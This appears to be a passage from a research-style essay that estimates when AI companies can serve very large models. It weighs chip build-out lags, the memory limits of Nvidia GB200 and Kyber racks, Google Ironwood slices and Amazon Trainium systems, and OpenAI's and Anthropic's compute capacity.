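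The second stage matters more because it is longer. Counted from February 2025, it ends between February and August 2026. These dates fit the growth of the large sites, but Nesov had the GB200 in mind when he wrote the rule, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. A better test is to compare the number of Blackwell chips a company had with the number it needed.

### Why the bulk arrives so late

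Installing any one chip is fairly quick. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip is in operation between one and a half and six months after Nvidia records the sale, with about three months the most likely. So a lag of 18 months or more has to come mainly from the time needed to make and install the whole quantity.

Nesov attributes the slow deployment of a new rack mainly to limited production capacity, rather than to redesigning the cooling and connections each time. Factories can make only so many chips, cables and cooling units a month, and there are only so many people to assemble racks, test them and put up buildings, so each part takes months to produce in the quantity required. Nesov thinks this may last up to two years for closely related systems that share production steps, such as the GB200 and GB300. A more elaborate process delays both the first rack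 and the last, leaving the time between them about the same.

A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose production lasts 24 months. At a constant rate, a fifth of the racks are finished after about 5 months and four fifths after 19. But output usually starts low and rises. If it rises steadily from zero, the total delivered grows with the square of the time:

share delivered = (*t* / *T*)²

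Here *t* is the time since production began and *T* is the length of the production period. If *T* is 24 months, the first fifth of the racks takes 10.7 months to produce, half takes 17 and four fifths takes 21.5. A company that needs most of its order before it can change its flagship model therefore has to wait until nearly the end of the period, even though it has been receiving racks for more than a year.

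Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. Its data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in Blackwell's first quarter to $62.3 billion in the same quarter a year later, and totalled $193.7 billion for the year ending January 2026. Some of that came from older chips and other products. Even if Blackwell made up only half of that year's total, the $11 billion from its first quarter would be about a tenth of all Blackwell revenue up to January 2026.

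Cloud contracts start gradually too. Meta agreed to rent $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at most a third of the full annual amount in early 2026.

When a fleet is growing fast, even a short installation time leaves many chips idle. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 69% of the AI chips it owned in operation at the end of 2025, and Meta 74%. It calculated these percentages, rather than measuring them, from the assumed lag of half a quarter to two quarters and the rate at which each company was buying chips.

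A rack that runs may still fall short of its specifications. Nesov described the reliability of the GB200 racks as a serious problem even in late 2025. Programmers also have to adapt software to each generation. SemiAnalysis gives an example from Rubin, Blackwell's successor. When a Blackwell chip switches to another expert in a model, the program has to rewrite a record in memory that holds the location of the weights. Rubin lets the program include the new location in the instruction itself, which saves time, but programmers have to change their code to use this feature.

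### What OpenAI had and what it needed

OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other losses. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, so about two thirds of what it had at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

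To estimate how much of this was Blackwell, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. That implies about 1.48 Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) for every Blackwell chip by the end of 2025. Including a share of the surrounding equipment, a Blackwell chip in a rack draws about 2,090 watts, compared with 1,453 for a Hopper chip. Blackwell therefore accounts for about 49% of the power, or 0.9 gigawatts.

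The true figure for racks was probably lower, because the estimate follows Nvidia's sales to all customers, and some of the Blackwell chips went into eight-chip servers instead of racks. The two sites Nesov counted add up to 0.5 gigawatts, although OpenAI may have had racks elsewhere. A range of 0.5 to 0.9 gigawatts seems reasonable.

OpenAI's needs are harder to establish. Nesov cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI required 1.4 gigawatts for inference alone in September 2025. He calculates that this would cost $13 billion to $17 billion a year, and that the total would be about $30 billion if training and experiments used the same amount of power.

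The estimate looks too high for OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate during 2025, its total for all purposes was about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of September. Epoch AI puts research and development at half of OpenAI's compute spending that year, which would leave about 0.7 gigawatts for serving. It also cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The annual rate of spending in September was probably higher than that, but not close to $30 billion.

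Microsoft might account for part of the difference, because it also serves OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, or about 0.35 gigawatts in September, which would bring the total for inference to a little over 1 gigawatt. For OpenAI's own service, a better estimate of the threshold is about 0.7 gigawatts in September and 0.95 at the end of the year.

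The lower threshold still supports Nesov's conclusion that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had to be small enough for servers with eight H100s, H200s or B200s, because there were too few GB200 racks to serve it to everyone. At the same steady growth rate, OpenAI would have had about 1.2 gigawatts at the beginning of August, half of it from before 2025, when Blackwell had barely gone on sale. That leaves at most 0.6 gigawatts of Blackwell chips to serve GPT-5, and probably much less, since Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips and OpenAI also had to train models. If Nesov is right about the servers, his memory formula limits GPT-5 to a little over one trillion parameters at full speed. OpenAI has not disclosed the size.

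### One year or eighteen months

At the end of 2025, about a year after the first deliveries, OpenAI needed roughly 0.95 gigawatts for serving and had at most about 0.9 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. The one-year value is therefore nearly right if OpenAI used all its Blackwell chips for serving and trained only on older ones.

It is unlikely to have done that. Nesov points out that the early part of a build-out has no special value for serving, because it is too small to bring a larger model to all users. It is more useful for reinforcement learning on the next model, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This training requires generating a lot of text, which is slow and expensive for a large model on old servers. The developer can serve the finished model on the same kind of hardware when the rest arrives.

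If OpenAI split its Blackwell chips equally between serving and research, it had less than 0.5 gigawatts of them for serving at the end of 2025. To have 0.95 gigawatts for serving, it would have needed 1.9 in total, which is 1 gigawatt more than Epoch AI's model implies. Nesov estimates that OpenAI would have about 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If it added only Blackwell chips, at a steady rate, the missing gigawatt would arrive in about six months, by mid-2026. The lag would then be 18 or 19 months, at the short end of Nesov's earlier rule. If OpenAI started with a Blackwell total of 0.5 gigawatts instead of 0.9, it would need about eight months, and the lag would be 20 or 21 months.

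This calculation holds constant the number of users and how they use the service, although demand was growing. It also leaves out the efficiency of the newer chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell rack does about 1.8 times as much computation per watt as an H100 server, so the same traffic on the same model would need less power. But a larger model uses more computation per token, which offsets some or all of that gain. For a company of OpenAI's size, a lag of 18 to 21 months fits the GB200 better than a lag of one year.

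### Trillium and the H100

Google made Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, generally available in December 2024. Nesov suggests that Google may have had enough Trillium chips to serve Gemini 3 Pro when the model came out eleven months later, in November 2025, and that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro probably didn't depend on them. Eleven months is just below his range of 12 to 18 months for the second stage. Google hasn't said which chips serve which model. Even if Nesov is right, Google may have had enough chips before the model was ready, so the lag from cloud access to sufficient supply could be shorter than eleven months.

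The H100 came out in 2022, so the one-year assumption implies that it reached volume in 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity, some of it older A100 chips. If half of that was for serving, 0.1 gigawatts was enough for all of OpenAI's users. The same calculation gives 0.95 gigawatts two years later. Nvidia was producing far more chips by then, but the capacity needed to serve OpenAI's users had risen more than ninefold. A one-year lag could therefore be right for the H100 but too short for the GB200, even if factories had worked equally fast in both cases.

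### Why a smaller company can go first

The same reasoning can be used to compare two companies at the same time. If the delivery rate rises steadily from zero, the time a company needs to reach its threshold grows with the square root of that threshold. A company that receives racks as fast as OpenAI but needs a quarter of the capacity waits half as long, so a lag of 18 months falls to nine. In practice the advantage is usually smaller, because companies with fewer users tend to order less hardware. If companies received racks in proportion to their users, they would all reach their thresholds at the same time.

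CoreWeave's first customers show how few racks a company can need to deploy a larger model. *Token economics* estimates that serving Gemini takes about 1,000 racks, so 70 racks could handle about 7% of Gemini's traffic. Cohere, IBM and Mistral shared their racks and also used them for training, but a company of that size could in principle have put a much larger model into general use in 2025.

xAI had a more unusual advantage, with a great deal of hardware and comparatively few users. Nesov expected in late 2025 that it could serve Grok 5, with its 6 trillion parameters, to all its users at a reasonable price from early 2026. If OpenAI had a model of the same size ready in January, he argued, it would have to limit use or charge more for several months, as it had done with GPT-4.5. xAI did not release Grok 5 on that schedule, so his comparison remains untested.

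## Google's TPU pods and Amazon's Trainium: the argument for 2027

Nesov's forecast for 2027 is based mainly on Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU. Ironwood has as much memory per chip as Nvidia's GB200 and reads it slightly more slowly, but Google can link far more of the chips into one scale-up system. Nesov compares the roughly 49 terabytes of HBM in a group of 256 Ironwood chips to the 14 to 20 terabytes in the racks Nvidia was delivering in the same period.

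### How Google links the chips

Each Ironwood chip has 192 gibibytes of HBM and reads it at 7,380 gigabytes a second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Six links connect it to neighbouring chips, two in each of three dimensions. Sixty-four chips form a cube, four to an edge, and the links at each face either wrap round to the opposite face or continue into another cube, in a pattern called a three-dimensional torus.

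*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) explains how Google joins the cubes. Each cube fills one rack. Copper connects the chips inside it, and optical fibres run from its faces to optical circuit switches, which pass light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal. Google can reset the switches to combine any racks in a pod, even ones far apart, and to leave out a faulty one. A full pod has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. A customer can use a smaller part, which Google calls a slice. Nesov's group of 256 chips is a slice of four cubes.

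Google counts memory in gibibytes, which puts the total for 256 chips at nearly 53 terabytes. The figure of 49 terabytes comes from counting each chip's memory as 192 gigabytes. That figure is better for comparison with Nvidia's racks, because the earlier figures for those also use the nominal size of the memory stacks.

### The limit for 256 chips

An Ironwood chip takes 192 ÷ 7,380 seconds, or 26 milliseconds, to read all its memory, and all 256 chips read at the same time. In Nesov's formula, a pass can take 37.5 milliseconds if users are to get 80 tokens a second. One slice needs 26, which would even allow 115 tokens a second. Two slices in a pipeline would need 39, which is just too long. The model therefore has to fit in one slice, with half the memory for weights and half for KV caches:

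256 × 192 GB ÷ 2 ≈ 24.6 TB of weights ≈ 49 trillion parameters at 4 bits

The same formula gives 27.6 trillion parameters for a pipeline of two GB200 racks, so Ironwood's advantage is less than a factor of two. Nesov's 30-trillion-parameter model for 2027 would take up 15 terabytes at four bits. The two racks could barely serve it at full speed if weights filled slightly more than half of their memory. That would leave about 88 gigabytes per package for caches, compared with 133 gigabytes per chip on Ironwood. When cache space limits the number of users, each Ironwood chip could serve about 50% more conversations than each Nvidia package. This would make the model considerably cheaper to run on Ironwood, but Nvidia's racks could run it too.

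Four-bit weights are also less convenient on Ironwood because it has no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. A program can store weights at four bits and convert them after reading, though the conversion takes extra work. At eight bits, the limit for the slice falls to about 25 trillion parameters, slightly below the limit for two GB200 racks at four bits.

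Google can avoid this limit by making the slice larger. A slice of 512 chips could hold 49 trillion parameters at eight bits, and reading memory would still take 26 milliseconds. By the formula alone, a full pod could hold a model with more than 1,700 trillion parameters, but communication would become a problem long before that size. Data for the farthest chip has to cross ten links in a 256-chip slice, and more in larger slices. In Nvidia's rack, any package can reach any other through a switch. An Ironwood chip can also send only 600 gigabytes a second across all six of its links, compared with 900 for a package in a GB200 rack. Mixture-of-experts models send data between chips in every layer, so a formula that counts only memory reading probably overstates the speed of a large slice more than that of a rack. Larger slices are also more likely to contain a failed part, which Patel and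 colleagues say reduces the benefit of the largest sizes.

### Amazon's smaller systems

Amazon's chips have less memory than Google's, and Amazon links fewer of them. Each Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 4.9 terabytes a second. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) describes this as 1.5 times the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth of Trainium2. A Trainium2 system has up to 64 chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists two sizes of Trainium3 scale-up system, one with 64 chips and one with 144.

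The table applies the formula to these systems at 80 tokens a second. Only the GB200 can use a pipeline of two systems at that speed. Model sizes are in trillions of parameters.

| System | Chips or packages | HBM (TB) | Full read (ms) | Limit at 4 bits | Limit at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 64 | 6.1 | 33 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Trainium3, smaller version | 64 | 9.2 | 29 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
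| Trainium3, larger version | 144 | 20.7 | 29 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Ironwood slice | 256 | 49 | 26 | 49 | 25 |
| Ironwood slice | 512 | 98 | 26 | 98 | 49 |
| Two GB200 racks | 144 | 27.6 | 24 | 27.6 | 13.8 |

Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, expected Amazon to deliver most of its 2026 Trainium3 chips in the smaller version of the system. This version has less memory than a single GB200 rack and could not quite serve a 10-trillion-parameter model at full speed. At 40 tokens a second, four of them in a pipeline could hold 37 trillion parameters. Amazon's hardware therefore gives little support to the 2027 forecast unless Anthropic accepts slower answers. Trainium3 does have one advantage over Trainium2 and Ironwood. Switches connect every chip to every other instead of a torus, a change Amazon made because it works better for mixture-of-experts models.

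Amazon's production also gives some evidence that the size of a scale-up system matters to the people who run large models. Trainium2 came in a 16-chip server or a 64-chip system made of four linked servers. Patel and colleagues report that most of the chips went into the 64-chip system because Anthropic, the largest customer, needed it to serve its models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic designed Claude Opus 4 to fit one of these systems and that the model has perhaps 3 trillion parameters. That number matches the limit for Trainium2 at eight bits, but Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size.

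### What Anthropic has ordered and what is running

Anthropic's agreements for TPUs and Trainium chips add up to many gigawatts, most of them for 2027 or later.

| Announced | Suppliers | Hardware | Capacity | Expected in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | Up to one million TPUs | Well over 1 GW | 2026 |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | Next-generation TPUs | Multiple GW | From 2027 |
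| April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |

The forecast for late 2026 depends on the first of these, which Anthropic announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025). One million chips would make about 3,900 slices of 256. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood chips from Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, and renting the other 600,000 from Google. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, is installing the purchased chips in buildings that belong to former cryptocurrency miners. Google had too little power in its own data centres and could take up to three years to sign a contract with a new landlord, so it promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack could not.

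Anthropic (2026) called the second agreement its largest commitment to computing capacity so far. Google Cloud (2026) says Anthropic will get part of this capacity as a cloud service and part as TPUs supplied by Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a filing in which Broadcom put its own part at about 3.5 gigawatts and said Anthropic's use of it depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. None of this capacity can help with a model released in 2026.

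Amazon's chips are further along. When Anthropic announced the third agreement, it was already using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It expected large numbers of Trainium3 chips only later in the year.

How many TPUs are running is much less clear. In October 2026, Anthropic published an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing confirms that some of the TPU capacity leased from Broadcom came online in 2026, with more to follow from 2027. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic does not state its capacity in gigawatts or break it down by chip type. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that on 30 June, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. Forlini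 (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

The accounts allow a rough estimate of how much capacity Anthropic needs for serving. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at most $640 million on free use. Together, that comes to about $6 billion a year. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia capacity costs $9 billion to $11 billion a year and that other chips might cost up to 25% less. At those prices, $6 billion would pay for roughly 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts.

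A gigawatt of Ironwood would therefore have been enough to serve all of Anthropic's users in early 2026, if Anthropic used it for nothing else. But at least two thirds of the company's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. Demand was also rising quickly. Second-quarter revenue was more than double first-quarter revenue, and Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply. By the end of 2026, Anthropic probably needed well over a gigawatt.

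Anthropic is also filling the gap with Nvidia hardware. It agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, with full delivery expected in December 2026 at about $3.1 billion a month. At Nesov's estimate of $11 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, including the provider's profit, this would pay for about 3 gigawatts. The real capacity could be far lower, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027, and short contracts tend to cost more per gigawatt. Even half that capacity would exceed the roughly one gigawatt of TPUs announced for 2026. If Anthropic wants to offer one large model across most of its fleet, Nvidia's memory limits will affect it too.

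### The forecast of late 2025

Nesov started from the model size that available training clusters could support. He estimated that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest models from Google and Anthropic in late 2025, were about the right size for the clusters of 2024, which had around 100,000 H100s. The clusters of 2026 would have about 400,000 GB200 packages and could do roughly ten times as much arithmetic. The best number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so it would rise about threefold, from his estimate of 1 trillion to about 3 trillion. At a sparsity of 8, this means around 25 trillion total parameters.

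He then asked who could serve such a model to many users. He thought the GB200 and GB300 racks installed during 2026 would be efficient for models with many trillions of parameters, but not for those with tens of trillions. Ironwood could handle the larger size, so he expected Google and Anthropic to deploy such models in late 2026 or early 2027. He expected OpenAI to spend 2026 catching up with the model sizes its rivals had reached in late 2025, though with better methods, and then to have to wait for Rubin Ultra.

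The claim about Nvidia's racks is the weakest step. Nesov's own 2026 formula puts a 25-trillion-parameter model within the limit for two GB200 racks. In a comment that spring, he wrote that a model can run across dozens of scale-up systems, although it runs much more efficiently if it fits in one. On that view, Ironwood makes very large models cheaper, but a company can offer them without it. A cost difference of perhaps 50% is unlikely to delay OpenAI by two years.

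The date for Google and Anthropic is also a little optimistic. Patel and colleagues put Ironwood's general availability about a year after Blackwell's, or around the end of 2025. If Google needed eleven months to accumulate enough chips, as Nesov suggested for Trillium, it would have had enough Ironwood by about November 2026. If it needed the 18 to 21 months that fit OpenAI's GB200 fleet, the date would be between June and September 2027. Ironwood might be quicker to install than the GB200, because its racks are simpler and use external cables instead of a dense internal backplane like Nvidia's, but Google was short of power. Early 2027 seems possible for a company that uses its new chips for serving first, and mid-2027 more likely for one that splits them between serving and research, as Anthropic does.

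### The models of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first apparent test. Before it came out, Nesov wrote that a rumoured Anthropic model larger than Opus would help show whether going beyond Opus was still worthwhile. He thought it probably wouldn't have tens of trillions of parameters, and that Anthropic plausibly didn't have enough Ironwood chips yet. He mentioned 10 trillion parameters as a size that would put a model in a class above Opus. His later figure of 10 trillion for Mythos 5 is also a guess.

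A shortage of hardware may have contributed to the restricted release of Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic admitted that rapid growth in consumer use had made Claude slower and less reliable at peak hours for free and paying users. These users were not running Mythos, so the slower, less reliable service is not evidence of its size.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. If Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as is reportedly the case with the 5.2 versions, and if the guess of 10 trillion parameters is right, Anthropic put a model of that size into general use several months before Nesov had forecast the next class. At four bits per parameter, such a model fits on one GB200 rack or one Ironwood slice. Its release would confirm that models had become larger than Opus 4, but would not show whether anyone can serve 25 or 30 trillion parameters.

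OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Based on estimates of its fleet, OpenAI should have had enough GB200 racks for a larger flagship between about June and September 2026, so the timing is consistent with a model too big for the old eight-chip servers. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size. Even if Astra is as capable as Anthropic's models, the forecast would not be refuted, because Nesov expected OpenAI to have better training methods and made no prediction about capability.

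Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in the autumn, should be the best test, since Google has the most direct access to Ironwood. Google trained Gemini 3 and all earlier versions entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. It probably trained Argon on TPUs and serves it on them too, but we can't infer from this which TPU generation it uses or how many chips run one copy.

Prices were a useful clue to the size of GPT-4.5, but they are less useful for these models. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. At that margin, a model could cost twice as much to serve at the same price, and Anthropic would still keep 70 cents of each dollar. Prices have also changed for reasons unrelated to size. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by about two thirds when it released Opus 4.5. It also says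 that typical work costs about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of better efficiency, and that its margin did not fall.

The choice of hardware wouldn't be obvious from the price either. For 8-bit arithmetic at 100 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at 18.1 cents on Ironwood, 22.2 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 27.6 cents on the B300. A company with a wide margin could easily absorb the difference.

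Speed is not a much better guide to a model's size. GPT-4.5 would have been slow because it needed a pipeline of several servers. Reading the weights of a model that fits in one Ironwood slice takes at most 26 milliseconds per pass, whether it has 10 trillion parameters or 40 trillion. So although an unusually slow model might be too large for its hardware, a fast one could be almost any size up to the slice's limit.

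Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each task to the chips that suit it best. It could therefore reserve Ironwood for its largest model and run smaller ones on other chips, or it could keep all its models small enough for Trainium, as Nesov expected it to do with Opus 5. Reserving Ironwood for the largest model would be good evidence for his forecast, but Anthropic has not said which models run on which chips.

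### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI's date of 2029 assumes that it has only Nvidia hardware, which was close to true when Nesov made the forecast. Patel and colleagues reported on 28 November 2025 that OpenAI had not deployed any TPUs. They also estimated that the company had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet, because Nvidia offered better terms to keep customers. They named OpenAI, Meta and xAI as potential buyers of TPUs and thought further deals were possible in the following quarters.

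An agreement on the scale of Anthropic's would move OpenAI's date considerably. Anthropic announced its order for a million TPUs in October 2025 and expected the capacity in 2026. In April 2026 it signed for several gigawatts more, starting in 2027. If OpenAI signed a similar contract in late 2026, it could expect its first large TPU sites in 2027 or 2028, depending on how much of Google's production others had already reserved. It would also need time to adapt its software, since TPUs are harder for outsiders to program than Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic was able to adapt partly because it had hired former Google engineers who knew the chips well.

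AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, is another possible source. OpenAI has a deal with AMD that lets it acquire up to 10% of AMD's shares. AMD's MI450X rack links 72 chips, the same number as Nvidia's, and AMD was aiming to have it ready by the end of 2026. Anthropic expects its first AMD capacity in 2027. If OpenAI received large numbers of these racks around the same time, it would not have to wait for Rubin Ultra, but it would still need more than a year of deliveries to serve all its users on them.

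## Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack: the argument for 2029

In Nesov's 2025 forecast, OpenAI, xAI and Meta would have to wait for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia planned to sell it from the second half of 2027 in a new rack called Kyber, with seven times the memory of the ordinary Rubin rack that came out in 2026. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028. If that is right, a large company that needs Kyber may have to wait until 2030. But Nesov's later calculations suggest a model with 30 trillion parameters can run on ordinary Rubin racks, which Nvidia is already shipping.

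### The roadmap of 2025

An ordinary Rubin package has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM. For Rubin Ultra, Nvidia planned four dies and 16 stacks, with a terabyte of memory, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington*. Nvidia presented the same specifications in March 2026, with sales to start in the second half of 2027. heise online's *Kyber Rack* presumed that no finished samples existed yet.

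Shilov reported in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* that a Kyber rack would hold 144 packages. That makes 576 compute dies and, at 1,024 gigabytes per package, about 147 terabytes of HBM.

Nvidia's product names are easy to misread. In 2025 Nvidia used the numbers in them to count compute dies, but in 2026 it went back to counting packages, so two of the names now refer to different machines than they did in 2025.

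| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | Rubin in one Oberon rack (72 packages, 144 dies) | Rubin Ultra in one Kyber rack (144 packages) |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra in one Kyber rack (144 packages, 576 dies) | Rubin Ultra in eight Oberon racks (576 packages) |

A 2025 forecast that mentions NVL576 therefore refers to the Kyber rack. The newer NVL576 is a larger system that spans eight racks. In *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (2026), SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing. Copper can't carry the signals between the racks, so the system needs optical links, probably with the optical parts mounted beside the switch chips. Nvidia had already built an eight-rack prototype with Blackwell chips and ordinary plug-in optical modules, but SemiAnalysis considers that approach too expensive to sell.

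### From late 2027 to 2029

In 2025, Nesov assumed that the KV caches would need at least as much memory as the weights, so a 30-trillion-parameter model would need about 30 terabytes. That is slightly more memory than two GB200 racks have, but one Kyber rack would have almost five times what the model needs.

The date is the time of the first deliveries plus the build-out lag. For OpenAI's GB200 fleet, a lag of 18 to 21 months fits the evidence best, while Nesov's more optimistic value is one year. The table applies both lags to Nvidia's original schedule and to the delayed one that SemiAnalysis reported. The delay of more than 12 months moves the first deliveries from the second half of 2027 to the second half of 2028.

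| System | First deliveries | Enough after 12 months | Enough after 18 to 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, original plan | July to December 2027 | July to December 2028 | January to September 2029 |
| Kyber, reported delay | July to December 2028 | July to December 2029 | January to September 2030 |

Under the original plan, this gives Nesov's estimate of 2029, or late 2028 if the build-out goes quickly. His argument was reasonable given the dates Nvidia had announced, but it depended on a completely new rack arriving on time. The GB200, also a new design, had been several months late.

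### The report of a delay

SemiAnalysis published its claim on X on 5 July 2026, about three months after Nvidia showed Kyber on stage. SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the rack's processors to its switches. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes it as saying that the board "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint".

Nvidia had prepared a fallback called NVL72x2, which joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper links. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reports that the company dropped it after its largest customers objected to running two linked cabinets as one machine. SemiAnalysis also expected the eight-rack NVL576 to slip or to ship in small quantities. If so, Nvidia would have no system larger than 72 packages to sell in volume in 2027. The Decoder's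 *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that Nvidia planned to make up for the missing Kyber racks with additional ordinary Rubin racks.

Nvidia replied on 6 July, "Our roadmap is intact." When Tom's Hardware asked whether this meant the original roadmap or one that had already changed, Nvidia gave no details. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, took the reply as a denial of a delay to 2028. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites suppliers in Taiwan who thought the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's plans for its chips. The Kyber rack could still be late without changing those plans, because Nvidia can sell Rubin Ultra chips in Oberon racks.

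The autumn statements are no more specific. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its quarterly results on 17 November, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track" but gave no date for Kyber. Two weeks later, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, but this is a small version of the ordinary 72-package Rubin rack, built for satellites, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026). Its planned launch in 2027 does not indicate when the large Kyber rack will be ready.

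A delay seems more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis named a specific part and cause, and Nvidia's answer would also fit a revised schedule. A clear statement that customers will receive Kyber racks in 2027 would settle the matter.

### One board for every connection

In an Oberon rack, copper cables connect the packages to the switch chips. Kyber replaces the cables with rigid circuit boards called midplanes. Compute trays plug into one side of a midplane and switch trays into the other, and thin copper traces inside the board carry the signals between them.

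The prototype SemiAnalysis described in March has 36 compute trays with four packages each and 12 switch trays with six switch chips each. Every package has one link to every switch chip, so data can travel between any two packages through a single switch. That requires 144 × 72, or 10,368 links, which all run through the rack's two midplanes. Without the midplanes, the processors can't work as one machine, however many Nvidia has. According to Tom's Hardware, a cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables, so going back to cables would be a major redesign.

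According to trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware, manufacturers make the board by pressing three sections of 26 layers each into a single stack of 78, almost a square metre in area. The traces are at most 25 micrometres apart, about a third of the width of a human hair. Their impedance, which determines how cleanly a fast signal travels, has to stay within 5% of its target. A high-end server motherboard has only 15 to 20 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. A defect in an inner layer can make an entire board useless.

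The more layers a board has, the more likely it is to have a defect. If each layer has a 99% chance of being free of defects, 82% of 20-layer boards will be good, but only 46% of 78-layer boards and 21% of 156-layer boards. The article on SpaceX's rack gives Kyber's board 156 layers, exactly twice the 78 used here. The higher figure may count both midplanes in the rack or describe a later design.

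Wasted midplanes alone probably wouldn't delay Kyber by a year. At the 600 kilowatts per rack that Nvidia first announced, a gigawatt of capacity takes about 1,700 racks and 3,300 midplanes. If that gigawatt costs $50 billion, each midplane supports about $15 million of it, so Nvidia could afford to throw away most of the midplanes its suppliers make. A long delay suggests that hardly any midplanes meet the electrical requirements, or that very few factories can make them.

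Nvidia has had trouble with fast copper links even in the ordinary Rubin rack, which uses cables. It cut each package's link speed from 3.6 to 3 terabytes a second, counting both directions, reportedly because the signals were not clean enough at the higher frequency (Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*).

SpaceX is developing its own rack, Kessel, which may show whether large midplanes are practical. It holds 72 Rubin packages and has an 84-layer midplane in place of the cables. If Kessel reaches volume production, board makers will have solved part of Kyber's problem. But Kessel is no larger a scale-up system than the rack it replaces, so it would not raise the limit on model size.

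### Two dies instead of four

Rubin Ultra has also changed. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report in April that production plans still centred on a two-die package. About a week before the Kyber report, SemiAnalysis said Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version. The remaining version has eight HBM stacks instead of 16, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad die Rubin Ultra GPU*.

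The stacks may also be smaller. To reach a terabyte per package, Nvidia needed stacks of 16 memory chips of 4 gigabytes each. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues* reports that Nvidia was scaling this design down. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov assumes stacks of 12 chips, or 48 gigabytes per stack. With four dies per package, these stacks would give a Kyber rack about 110 terabytes. With two dies, a Kyber rack would have about 55 terabytes and an Oberon rack about 28.

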